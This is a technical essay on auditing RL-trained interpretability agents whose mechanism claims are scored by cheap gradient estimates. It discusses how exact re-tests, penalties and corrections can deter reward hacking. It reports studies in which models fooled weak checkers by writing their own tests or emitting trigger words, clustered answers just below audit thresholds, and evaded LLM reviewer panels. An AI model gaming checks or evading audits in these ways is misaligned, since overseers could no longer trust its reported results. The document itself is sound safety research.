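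Both directions matter because they can give opposite results. Suppose the right answer appears only if a head and the rest of the model both have their clean activations. Inserting the head's contrasting activation into the clean run removes the answer, but inserting its clean activation into the contrasting run does not restore it. If either the head or the rest of the model is enough on its own, the first insertion leaves the answer in place and the second restores it.

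Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two directions differ by exactly the interaction between the component and the rest of the model. They used exact patching to rank the attention heads of several models in each direction. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two directions was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ by a single word. For name completion, the correlation was 0.919 when the contrasting prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. It was 0.10 for the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL.

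A gradient check approximates only one direction. If a claim passes the exact test in that direction but fails in the other, the failure is not an approximation error, and the developer should record it separately. The claim may still be too broad, for example if the agent wrote that a head "causes" the behaviour without specifying whether the head is necessary or sufficient.

The developer needs to patch components jointly because their individual effects do not determine their combined effect. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with their activations from prompts about unrelated names, the logit difference fell by 3.68 on average. It fell by more when they replaced only the 26 heads of the known circuit. The developer tests whether a set suffices by patching everything outside it, and can test whether the set is complete by patching the set itself and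 then checking, as Gong and colleagues do, whether other components have become important.

### Sampling against a model that adapts

Kramár and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested their methods on fixed estimates. The components did not change in response to the audit, whereas the claims of an agent in training would. The nearest test with a model that does adapt comes from programming. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to solve coding problems, using a weak check that the model could fool by supplying its own test function. A stronger check ran the real tests on a sample of the answers that had passed. At the start, about a quarter of the model's answers fooled the weak check.

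The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and GRPO compared them with one another. If k of K answers pass and the rest all receive the same lower reward, the advantage of each passing answer is:

advantage = √((K − 1) × (K − k) / (K × k))

With K = 16, this is 3.75 if one answer passes, 0.97 if eight pass and 0.25 if 15 pass. Training therefore reinforces a false answer most strongly when few others pass. Li and colleagues audited all the passing answers to each problem, starting with the problems that had the fewest, and stopped after checking about a third of all passing answers.

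This rule reduced false passes to almost zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Auditing the same fraction of passing answers in random problem order, with the same penalty, left false passes at 36–52% of answers in the last ten steps, close to the 53% without any audits. The targeted rule used about half as many checks, because fewer answers passed as the false ones disappeared. In the first five steps, 55–63% of its checks found a false pass, compared with 44–46% under the random order.

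A gradient check could create the same pattern. If only one of 16 claims about a behaviour passes and that claim is false, training reinforces it most strongly, so behaviours with few accepted claims should be re-tested more. However, a recurring error for a component that many claims name could let most of a group pass, and this rule would re-test that group last.

The targeted rule also failed in two ways. When Li and colleagues checked only a tenth of the passing answers, 40–45% of late answers were still false passes, while checking a fifth suppressed them. And when a detected false pass counted only as an ordinary failure, false passes spread to problems where most answers passed. The share of false passes that came from problems with at least 12 passing answers rose from about half to over 80%, and the problems the rule targeted then contained no more false passes than randomly selected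 ones. A developer can detect such a shift by choosing part of the sample at random, because random checks then find false passes about as often as targeted ones.

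## Putting exact re-tests into the reward

A re-test that exposes a false claim changes the agent's later claims only if the result affects the reward. If the developer only logs the result, the false claim keeps its score and training still reinforces it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), a second model estimates how likely each response is to exploit the reward model, and flagged responses receive a lower reward. For mechanism claims, an exact test can replace that estimate, and the developer has to choose how the result changes the score.

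Suppose the developer re-tests each claim with probability q. The claim about the gate that moves from 0 to 8 has a gradient-estimated score of 2.0 and an exact score of 0.5, so the estimate overstates the score by 1.5. The agent could instead submit an accurate claim about another component, for which both scores are 1.0. A sound reward would be higher for the accurate claim.

### Replacing the cheap score

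The simplest rule pays the exact score for checked claims and the cheap score for all others:

average reward = (1 − q) × cheap + q × exact = exact + (1 − q) × (cheap − exact)

The average reward therefore still includes a share 1 − q of the overstatement. At q = 0.1, the overstated claim receives 1.85 on average, more than the accurate one. The accurate claim receives more only when q exceeds two thirds.

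Experiments with other kinds of reward mostly agree. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on scores from a learned reward model and used two stronger reward models as the trusted measure. After training without audits, separate judge models preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 66.6% of the time. Auditing 5% of answers, by replacing the original score with the trusted one, raised this only to 68.0%.

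*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested larger shares on arithmetic tasks, with a checker that accepted wrong answers if they contained a trigger such as the word "python". Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that using a perfect checker at every tenth training step in these tests turned stalled learning into delayed learning. They add that preventing a collapse required using it at every second step, and that even then the model kept producing the trigger.

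A result from Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, looks like an exception. They trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded it with the logarithm of the probability that the same model, acting as judge, would call the answer correct. After long training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. Showing the judge the true answer for 1% of the problems prevented most of the collapse. The verified examples may have improved the judge, which was also being trained, whereas an audit does not improve a gradient formula. The logarithm can also penalize heavily, since a probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.1 but a probability of 0.001 gives −6.9.

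Replacement has another weakness in GRPO. If every accepted claim in a group is false and the developer catches them all, the rewards become equal and training doesn't discourage such claims. Li and colleagues audited every passing answer to their programming problems in three runs and scored the false ones as ordinary failures. Near the end of training, between 1% and 21% of answers were still false passes. Scoring false passes lower than ordinary failures eliminated them.

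### Correcting in proportion

The developer can instead enlarge each correction to make up for the claims that nobody checked. An unchecked claim earns its cheap score, and a checked claim earns:

reward = cheap + (exact − cheap) / q

Averaging over both cases gives the exact score:

(1 − q) × cheap + q × [cheap + (exact − cheap) / q] = cheap + (exact − cheap) = exact

At q = 0.1, the overstated claim earns 2.0 nine times in ten and 2.0 − 15 = −13 the other time, for an average of 0.5. The accurate claim earns 1.0 whether or not the developer checks it.

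This rule also restores credit for components whose effects the estimate understates. A claim about head 4.11 in GPT-2 small would earn its estimate of 0.174 nine times in ten and 6.08 the other time, which averages 0.765, the head's exact effect. If the approximate check only accepts or rejects claims, the developer also has to re-test some rejected claims, because a true claim that the check rejected can't recover its reward any other way.

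The drawback is noise. The correction adds (exact − cheap) / q with probability q and nothing otherwise, so it increases the variance of the reward by:

added variance = (1 − q) / q × (exact − cheap)²

For the overstated claim at q = 0.1, this variance is 9 × 2.25 = 20.25, so the standard deviation is 4.5. The claim should earn 0.5 less on average than the accurate claim, but after 100 submissions its average reward still has a standard error of 0.45, almost as large as that difference.

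| Audit rate | Average reward under replacement | Checked reward under proportional correction | Average under proportional correction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.93 | −28 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 10% | 1.85 | −13 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 1.70 | −5.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 1.25 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The variance depends on the squared error, so a better estimate reduces it greatly. The five-step curvature correction estimates this claim at 0.52. Using that as the approximate score lowers the standard deviation at q = 0.1 from 4.5 to about 0.06. A refined approximation can therefore be a good starting point for correction with exact re-tests, even if it would be exploitable as the whole reward.

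### How clipping and normalising undo the correction

The guarantee holds only if the rare, extreme rewards reach the training algorithm unchanged. If the program clips rewards below −1 to −1, the overstated claim earns an average of 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7, again more than the accurate claim.

Normalising rewards within a group causes a less obvious failure. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which is harmless, but it also divides by the standard deviation, which depends on which claims the developer happened to check. Suppose a group contains four overstated claims and four accurate ones, with q = 0.1. Without the division, an overstated claim has an average advantage of 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so training discourages it.

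Dividing by the standard deviation changes the sign of the result. In 66% of such groups, the developer checks none of the overstated claims, and each gets an advantage of +0.94. If the developer catches exactly one, its reward of −13 also raises the standard deviation, so its advantage is only −2.5, while the three uncaught claims still get +0.46 each. Averaged over all possible cases, an overstated claim has an advantage of about +0.5, so training would favour it.

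Li and colleagues prove that a normalised advantage in a group of K answers can't fall below −(K − 1)/√K, however large the correction. They also tested the rule on arithmetic puzzles that a model could cheat on by changing the target number. Without the division, fewer than 1% of late answers were false passes in every run, whereas one run with the division ended at 19%.

One remedy is to drop the division. Another is to re-test whole groups and correct the advantages instead of the rewards. For each re-tested group, the program calculates the normalised advantages from both the approximate and the exact scores, then adds the difference (exact minus approximate), divided by q, to the approximate advantages. The resulting advantages are correct on average, but noisier than those from re-testing every group.

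On the arithmetic puzzles, both unbiased corrections made false passes rare, but models trained with them solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than models trained with targeted audits and a penalty on the same budget. Models trained with everything audited came within about two points of those trained with targeted audits. On average, the corrected advantages give the same update as auditing everything, so the loss came from the noise and from how the rule distributed the audits.

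El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, use exact results more sparingly. They measure how often a checker wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers in a calibration sample, then shift and rescale all later rewards with the same formula. Dividing by the standard deviation would cancel this correction, so they either skip that step or estimate what the standard deviation would be without errors. With real reward models, the correction raised accuracy on school mathematics by up to 6.7 percentage points.

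However, a shared formula can't change the order of two claims, so a false claim that always passes the gradient check would still earn the top reward. Gupta and Joshi report that a correction of this kind failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. A shared formula is therefore a poor substitute for correcting individual claims.

Moya and colleagues change the training update directly. They calculate the direction that would make the audited false answers less likely, remove any part of it that would slow the growth in accepted answers, and add the rest to the ordinary update. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the number of correct answers rises when accepted answers increase and the false ones among them decrease.

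The test used a digit-replacement task whose verifier checked only the last two digits. After ordinary GRPO training, 99.4% of answers were accepted but only 2.2% were correct. The modified update reached 95.2% correct when a quarter of accepted answers were audited. Unlike this verifier, a gradient check also rejects true claims about components whose effects it understates, so the method would need adapting for interpretability agents.

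### A fixed penalty for failed checks

A developer can also set a fixed penalty P for any claim that fails its re-test. Suppose a false claim earns B if nobody re-tests it and −P if the developer does, while honest work earns h on average. The false claim's average reward is (1 − q) × B − q × P, which is below h when:

q > (B − h) / (B + P)

If B = 1 and an agent's honest investigations produce an accepted claim 40% of the time (h = 0.4), the developer has to check more than 30% of claims when P = 1, or more than 10% when P = 5.

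| Penalty | Audit rate needed if h = 0.4 | Audit rate needed if h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 90% |
| 1 | 30% | 45% |
| 5 | 10% | 15% |
| 20 | 2.9% | 4.3% |

The last column describes behaviours whose mechanisms are hard to find. An audit rate that deters false claims on average may be too low for these, so the developer should base the rate on the hardest behaviours in the training set.

The formula helps explain why random audits failed in the programming experiments by Li and colleagues. A pass earned 3.5, an ordinary failure 0.5 and a detected false pass −2.5. On a problem that the model cannot solve, honest work earns 0.5, so the required rate is 3.0 / 6.0 = 50%. Random audits covered only 33% of passing answers, while targeted audits covered every passing answer on the problems they reached.

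Larger penalties helped less than the formula predicts. Lowering the reward for a detected false pass to −11.5 should reduce the required audit rate to 20%. But even with 40% of passing answers audited, false passes stayed suppressed in only one of four runs. With targeted audits of 10%, they stayed rare for about 15 steps and then returned. These runs normalised rewards within groups, which limits how much a larger penalty can add.

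Wang and colleagues compared rare audits carrying large fines with frequent audits carrying small ones. They replaced the score of each audited answer and subtracted a fine of F for every unit of overstatement beyond a tolerance, keeping the audit rate q times F equal to 1. Auditing 2% of answers with F = 50 gave a win rate of 67.2%, barely above the 66.6% without audits. Auditing 20% with F = 5 gave 71.4%. They attribute part of the difference to noise, because a few heavily fined answers dominated each update when audits were rare.

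This also bears on the proportional correction, whose reward for a checked claim can be rewritten as:

reward = exact − (1 − q) / q × (cheap − exact)

It amounts to replacement plus a penalty of (1 − q) / q for each unit of overstatement, close to the 1 / q that Wang and colleagues used. At very low audit rates, it would probably have the same noise.

### Honest claims that fail a re-test

Exact results vary between prompts, so true claims sometimes fail. Suppose a claim passes if a component's measured effect is at least 0.10. If the true effect is 0.12 and the re-test has a standard error of 0.03, the claim will fail one re-test in four.

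With B = 1, q = 30% and P = 1, such a claim earns 1 − 0.3 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.85 on average. If the developer raises P to 20 and keeps q at 30%, the claim earns −0.58 on average, and the agent does better by submitting nothing. Large penalties therefore train the agent not to report modest effects, while claims about obvious ones still earn a positive reward on average. The Circuit Detective agent nearly stopped submitting answers under a severe penalty, although its bonus for testing also contributed.

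Reducing q to 2.9%, as P = 20 requires, would bring the borderline claim's average back to 0.85. But about one in 140 submissions of that claim would then incur a penalty of 20 times the usual reward, which would make training much noisier.

A tolerance protects honest claims better. If the developer penalises a claim only when its measured effect is more than two standard errors below the threshold, here below 0.04, the claim with a true effect of 0.12 fails about 0.4% of the time instead of 25%. Many false claims with effects between 0.04 and 0.10 would escape the penalty, but the developer can still replace their approximate scores with the exact ones. Wang and colleagues set their tolerance at the 90th percentile of overstatement in the starting model's answers, so ordinary errors incur no extra penalty.

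### What auditing theory adds

Economists study a similar problem in models of costly state verification, which go back to Robert Townsend's work in 1979. In these models, a lender can learn a borrower's true income only by paying for an audit. In the basic version, the lender audits borrowers who report too little income to repay, because those are the reports a liar gains from. The same reasoning favours auditing the mechanism claims that earn the most reward.

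Inspection games show why the developer should commit to an audit rate in advance. Suppose an undetected false claim is 20 times as bad for the developer as running an audit. A developer who decides each time whether to audit will do so only if more than 5% of claims are false. If the agent cheats less than that, the audits stop and cheating becomes worthwhile again, so in equilibrium about 5% of claims are false. The developer can avoid this by continuing to audit at a rate above the deterrence threshold, even when the audits find nothing.

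Research on peer grading, in which students mark one another's work and a teacher re-marks a sample, suggests a different reward for unchecked claims. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) looks for the lowest checking rate that makes honest marking the only stable outcome, or the best one for all students. It concludes that rewarding unchecked marks based on how they compare with other students' marks makes things worse. In *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019), unchecked marks receive no reward.

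The equivalent here is to reward a checked claim with exact / q and an unchecked claim with zero. The average is again the exact score, but the variance is (1 − q) / q × exact². At q = 0.1, the variance for the overstated claim is 2.25, compared with 20.25 under the proportional correction. For the accurate claim, it is 9 instead of 0. Using the approximate score therefore reduces noise only when its error is smaller than the exact effect.

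### Agents that reason and agents that follow gradients

Most of this theory assumes an agent that knows the audit odds and maximises its expected reward. An agent that only follows gradients responds to the rewards it has actually received, so some results carry over and others don't:

| Result | Agent that reasons about audit odds | Agent that only follows gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional correction pays the exact score on average | Removes the incentive to overstate | Gives the right average update if the algorithm neither clips nor normalises rewards |
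| Penalty threshold for q | Can deter false claims before the first audit | Gives the direction of the average update, but only audits that happen can teach it |
| A larger penalty can replace frequent audits | Holds if the agent cares only about its average reward | Unreliable, because rare penalties make training noisy |
| Honest marking under peer-grading rules | Holds under the stated assumptions | No guarantee |

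If each claim has a 1% chance of being re-tested (q = 1%), there is a 37% chance that an agent's first 100 false claims all escape a check. At q = 10%, the chance is about 0.003%. An agent that knows about the penalty may never submit false claims, but if it does submit 100 and none are checked, gradient training would reinforce them all. Even if the updates are right on average, the resulting change in the weights may not be, because common optimisers rescale updates in ways that depend on past noise.

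Wang and Huang assume only that an agent behaves as if it maximised some objective. That may be true of an agent at the end of long training, but the assumption doesn't show how many audits the agent needs to reach that point.

Agents of either kind can adapt to predictable audits. Wang and colleagues audited answers whenever two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed amount, and found about 3.7% more answers than expected with disagreement just below that limit. The comparison with random audits was inconclusive. An agent could produce such a pattern without reasoning explicitly about audits.

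Agents that reason can also use explanations of why they failed. Huang and colleagues told agents to evade a panel of language-model reviewers and gave them up to five attempts. The agents succeeded on 40.5% of model-task pairs when they saw the panel's reasons and their earlier attempts, and on 20.3% when they saw only a rejection. An exact test is harder to fool than a panel, but it is still sensible to return the reward without revealing which prompts or errors produced it.

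### Watching the gap during training

The developer should also use exact re-tests to track the gap between the cheap and exact scores:

1. At regular checkpoints, draw a random sample of the claims that the agent has just submitted.
2. Calculate both scores with the same prompt pairs, output score and patch direction.
3. Average the cheap score minus the exact score separately for each kind of claim, so that overstated and understated components don't cancel.
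4. Compare the result with the gap at the start of training.

If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 across claims, its average over a sample of 300 has a standard error of about 0.03. An increase in that average of more than about 0.08 between two checkpoints is then unlikely to be due to chance. A widening gap suggests that training is pushing the agent toward claims with larger errors, while a constant gap may do little harm.

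Tracking the exact score alone can miss this. In one run by Wang and colleagues, the exact score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the approximate score kept rising. At step 50, 7% of the approximate score's gain had no matching gain in the exact score, and by step 600 that share had grown to 39%. A developer who waited for the exact score to fall would have let the run continue.

A checker's low error rate before training is also weak evidence that training will go well. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* found that a checker's overall error rate did not reliably predict how training would turn out. Gupta and Joshi describe another case, in which a model trained on its own majority votes. The accuracy of its rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. They recommend recording a trusted reward alongside the training reward and measuring the checker's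 errors on the model's own outputs.

When the gap widens, the developer should pause training and use the re-tests to find which claims are responsible. The developer should then score those claims exactly, use a better approximation for them or stop rewarding them. Resuming from a checkpoint saved before the gap widened is safer, since the agent may otherwise keep a preference it has already learned.

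### Choosing among finished reports

Random audits are much less useful when a developer picks the best of many reports. Training averages over thousands of rewards, but selection depends only on the highest score, so an overstated report is chosen whenever it isn't audited. The proportional correction can make this worse. With q = 0.1, a checked claim about head 4.11 scores 6.08, so the head could rank above a component with several times its effect.

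The developer should instead shortlist reports by their approximate scores, test each one exactly and choose by the exact scores. In the earlier example with concentrated errors, picking the largest of 1,000 estimates gave an average exact effect of 1.1. Testing the top 20 exactly would raise this to about 3.2, because the shortlist would nearly always include the best of the claims whose estimates were accurate.

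Testing sixteen reports of ten claims each takes two to five minutes on Gemma-2-9B, again with 200 patched runs per claim. The shortlist can still omit a good report about components whose effects the gradient approximation understates, so if there are only a few reports, the developer should run the exact tests on all of them.

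## What an exact intervention does not establish

An exact re-test removes only the approximation error from a claim's score. Even if every claim is tested exactly, an agent can still earn reward for a claim that holds only under one kind of test, or for a wrong explanation of a component that does matter.

### Components with a backup

Suppose head A adds 3.0 to the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. Head B writes nothing when A's contribution is present, but adds 2.4 to that difference when it is missing. The contrasting prompt uses unrelated names, so on that prompt A adds nothing to the logit difference between the original two names, and B writes nothing.

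| Activations replaced in the clean run | Logit difference | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | – |
| A | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| B | 3.0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | −3.0 |

With a threshold of 1.0, an exact test accepts the claims that head A does not matter and that head B does not matter. Both claims are true when only one head is patched at a time, but patching both together removes the whole logit difference, which is five times the sum of their separate effects.

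Patching in the other direction reveals an effect only for A. Inserting A's clean activation into the contrasting run raises the logit difference from 0 to 3.0. B is inactive in the clean run, so inserting its clean activation changes nothing. B therefore looks irrelevant in both directions, and its effect of 2.4 appears only when the developer patches A as well.

An agent could earn reward by labeling every head that has a good backup as unimportant. It could also submit a circuit that contains B but not A. That circuit keeps 2.4 of the 3.0, or 80%, so it passes if the developer requires 75%, even though it omits the head the model normally uses.

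Once a developer suspects A, finding its backup in GPT-2 small takes one run for each of the other 143 heads on each prompt pair. If the developer doesn't suspect a particular head, there are 10,296 pairs of heads to try, and 487,344 triples in case the backup also has a backup. Larger models have the same problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a study by McGrath and colleagues in which backup behaviour hid the importance of components in large language models.

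A large effect from patching several components together cannot be attributed to any one of them. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored several adjacent neuron layers of GPT-2 XL at once on factual prompts. The largest joint effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the largest sum of single-layer effects, depending on how many layers they restored. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak. If an agent cites such a joint test for the claim "layer 15 matters", its evidence is exact but only establishes the effect of restoring the layers together.

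### The choice of test

The exact effect of an intervention depends on what replaces the activation. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference on the clean prompt, 1.6 on average over the task's prompts and 0.4 on the contrasting prompt. Replacing its output on the clean prompt with zeros lowers the logit difference by 2.0, replacing it with the output from the contrasting prompt lowers it by 1.6, and replacing it with the average output lowers it by only 0.4. With a threshold of 1.0, the claim that this head matters passes the first two tests and fails the third. The third test is narrower because replacing the output with its average removes only what varies between prompts.

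The result of an exact intervention also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared replacing a key word with a similar one and adding random noise to the word's embedding. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of the middle neuron layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. On name completion in GPT-2 small, the two methods identified different attention heads. Noise seems to disrupt the mechanism as well as remove information. The heads that copy the name normally give the right name 0.58 of their attention. Replacing a name preserved this pattern with the names exchanged, but noise left the attention split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words where possible.

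Even with sensible replacements, the result depends on which words are replaced. In prompts like the one about Mary and John, tests that altered the second "John" missed most of the three main name-copying heads. When the tests altered the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version found all three. An agent that altered the second "John" could therefore cite exact effects to support a report that most of these heads hardly matter.

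The output score can also hide components. Head 11.10 works against the right answer, but on the spoiled prompts the right name had an average probability of only 0.03. The head could not lower that average by more than 0.03, and its effect fell below the detection cut-off. The logit difference has no such floor, and using it revealed the head.

For whole circuits, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices that define an ablation:

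- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths
- what value to insert
- at which positions in the text
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

The seven earlier studies they reviewed all made different choices. They concluded that a faithfulness score partly reflects the researchers' choices, because the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation. For example, restoring a circuit's clean activations in a contrasting run lets the signal travel through edges outside the circuit, while ablating all of those edges prevents this. Later work found similar sensitivity for single components. In 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared two patch directions and found that the resulting rankings of heads were almost independent on one task.

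A developer can stop the agent from choosing a favourable test by fixing the test in advance, but the result is still specific to that test. A claim that a circuit is faithful is incomplete without the ablation, the prompts and the score used to test it.

### Directions that the model may not use

Agents can also make claims about a direction within an activation, meaning a weighted mix of the activation's numbers. Patching a direction changes the activation only along that direction. An agent can choose from infinitely many directions, and patching some of them changes the output by a route the model does not normally use.

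Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero. Now run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5:

| Direction patched | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
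| The third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| An equal mix of the first two numbers | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both patches produce the output for 5. But the mix works because the difference in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, moves the second number away from zero, its value for every real input.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Patching along a direction trained to carry the order of the two names, in the neurons of layer 8, reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. Patching all the neurons in that layer raised it by 8%, slightly helping the right answer. After they removed the part of the direction that later layers cannot read, the reduction was only 13.5%. A direction trained on the residual stream kept most of its effect, with a reduction of 140.7% before the same removal and 127.5% after it. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

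Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They think such directions reveal how networks spread information over many numbers. They also show that the accepted direction in the small network, the third number, fails the removal test. The part of that direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it gives 1.8 instead of 5.

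This objection is partly right. The 1.8 depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the full output of 5, but so does rescaling the suspicious mix. Without rescaling, the mix gives 2.6, which is more than the accepted direction gives. The removal test therefore cannot identify the direction that this network uses. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden numbers would exchange the two roles. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix separate components of the model.

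The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. The direction in the neurons changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that three components with effects of this size would together flip the answer. Wu and colleagues' own results suggest that a low flip rate is weak evidence against structure. In layer 8, a direction trained on any single attention head flipped 0% of answers, but one trained on the layer's whole attention output flipped about 48%. The stronger reason to doubt the direction in the neurons is that patching their entire layer did not have a similar effect.

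Tanyel and Ayvaz made that comparison at 18,221 sites in six small models, where a site is one part of the sentence at one layer. At 16,489 of these sites, the trained direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation. At 4,300 sites, the direction changed the output even though copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small.

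They suggest measuring the effect of the whole activation as well as that of the direction, and not counting it as stronger evidence about the site if the direction's effect is larger. The comparison takes only a few forward passes, so a spot-check can include it. But it compares only the size of the effects, so the suspicious mix in the three-number network would pass, because its effect is exactly the same as the whole activation's. A larger effect also does not prove that a direction is spurious, since the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept has a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%).

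### A real effect with a wrong explanation

A component can matter even if the agent is wrong about what it does. On the prompt about Mary and John, a head would support "Mary" whether it copies the name mentioned once or the name that appears first. If patching the head lowers the logit difference by 1.2, that result is consistent with both explanations.

The two explanations predict different results when the first two names are swapped. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", patching a head that copies the unrepeated name still lowers the score, but patching a head that copies the first name raises it. An exact test can therefore reject one explanation in favour of another, but only if someone has thought of both and written prompts on which they differ. An agent rewarded for the size of the effect has no reason to look for such prompts.

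Wu and colleagues criticise an experiment that trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The experiment could confirm only that the patch returns the other prompt's answer, which would be true of many directions. Testing on facts the agent has not seen would be more informative. Wu and colleagues also cite work on GPT-2 XL in which neurons that responded strongly to a concept had little or no effect on predictions that used it, so a description can match a component's activity and still give no information about its causal role.

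Published explanations can have this problem too. Besides the supposed previous-word head in Pythia-160M, Haklay and colleagues found mismatches among heads that earlier researchers had described as fetching the contents of a box in a story. To test whether two heads share a function, they swap the weights that determine where each head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what it writes. They average the two results, but a developer who kept them apart could see whether a description is wrong about where the head attends or about what it writes.

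### What a finite number of interventions can certify

Even when the test and the wording are right, a developer can try only some prompts. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out which claims a finite experiment can establish. A certificate, in their terms, is a rule that accepts a false claim with a probability of at most α, whatever the real mechanism. The cost depends on D, the average evidence per intervention that separates the real mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false:

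average number of interventions ≥ ln(1/α) / D

If D is zero, no amount of data helps. In one example, two small networks have identical input–output behaviour at a chosen delay but different internal wiring. Input–output trials at that delay cannot distinguish them, however many are run, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

For circuits, the test exchanges a set of attention heads between two prompts and counts how often the model switches to the other prompt's answer. Suppose an agent claims that a set succeeds more than 90% of the time, and α = 5%. If the true rate is 95%, D is 0.0167, so the certificate needs at least about 180 interventions on average. If the true rate is 91%, it needs at least about 5,200. Checking an agent therefore takes far more interventions when its claims barely clear the threshold.

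Tests on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters certified 220 of 223 claims that some set of at most k heads suffices, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. Proving such a claim takes only one set that works. Proving that no smaller set works means ruling out every smaller set, which took about 1,000 interventions for all the single heads of a model and 100,000 to 300,000 for all the pairs.

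Exact tests are also subject to the winner's curse. The usual practice is to measure many candidate sets on the same prompts and accept the claim if any of them clears the threshold. In GPT-2 models, this accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Each intervention was exact, but the error came from selecting a set that scored well by chance on those prompts. An agent that searches through many circuits can exploit this without using gradients, so the developer should re-test the winning set on fresh prompts or use a certificate that accounts for the search.

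A model's high accuracy on a task is weak evidence about which circuit it uses. GPT-2 small needs three heads to reach a 90% success rate on name completion, but five models with the same design, trained from different random starting points, need only two. All six are at least 98.9% accurate. An agent that recalls a published circuit may therefore be wrong about a nearly identical model.

A certificate covers the claim as worded. He and colleagues also certified that removing one direction from the residual stream stops five models from refusing most harmful requests. Refusal rates fell from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. They conclude that refusal depends on one direction, which is a slightly stronger claim than the test supports. In the three-number network, removing the suspicious mix also takes the output to zero, although the network normally sends no signal through that mix. The refusal directions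 are better supported than the mix because they come from average differences between harmful and harmless requests, not from training for a large effect.

### Which claims a spot-check can settle

| Claim | What an exact re-test can do |
|---|---|
| Patching this component alone changes the score by at least a stated amount, on prompts of a stated kind | Settle it, up to sampling error |
| This set of components suffices on more than 90% of such prompts | Settle it by patching jointly on fresh prompts |
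| This component does not matter | Settle it for single patches; backups need joint patches |
| The model uses this direction | Show that the direction can change the output; normal use needs further evidence, such as the effect of the whole activation |
| This head copies the unrepeated name | Reject it in favour of a rival explanation that predicts something different |
| No smaller circuit exists | Settle it for very small sets; the number of larger sets soon becomes unmanageable |
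| The explanation holds for every prompt | Find a counterexample, but never confirm the claim |

A developer can also test the agent's explanations on models that researchers built to run a known algorithm, and count how many are wrong. This measures the agent's overall reliability, but it doesn't show whether a particular claim about another model is true. The error rate may also understate how often the agent is wrong about trained language models, because a small model built to run one program may lack the backups and shared mechanisms that make trained models hard to explain.
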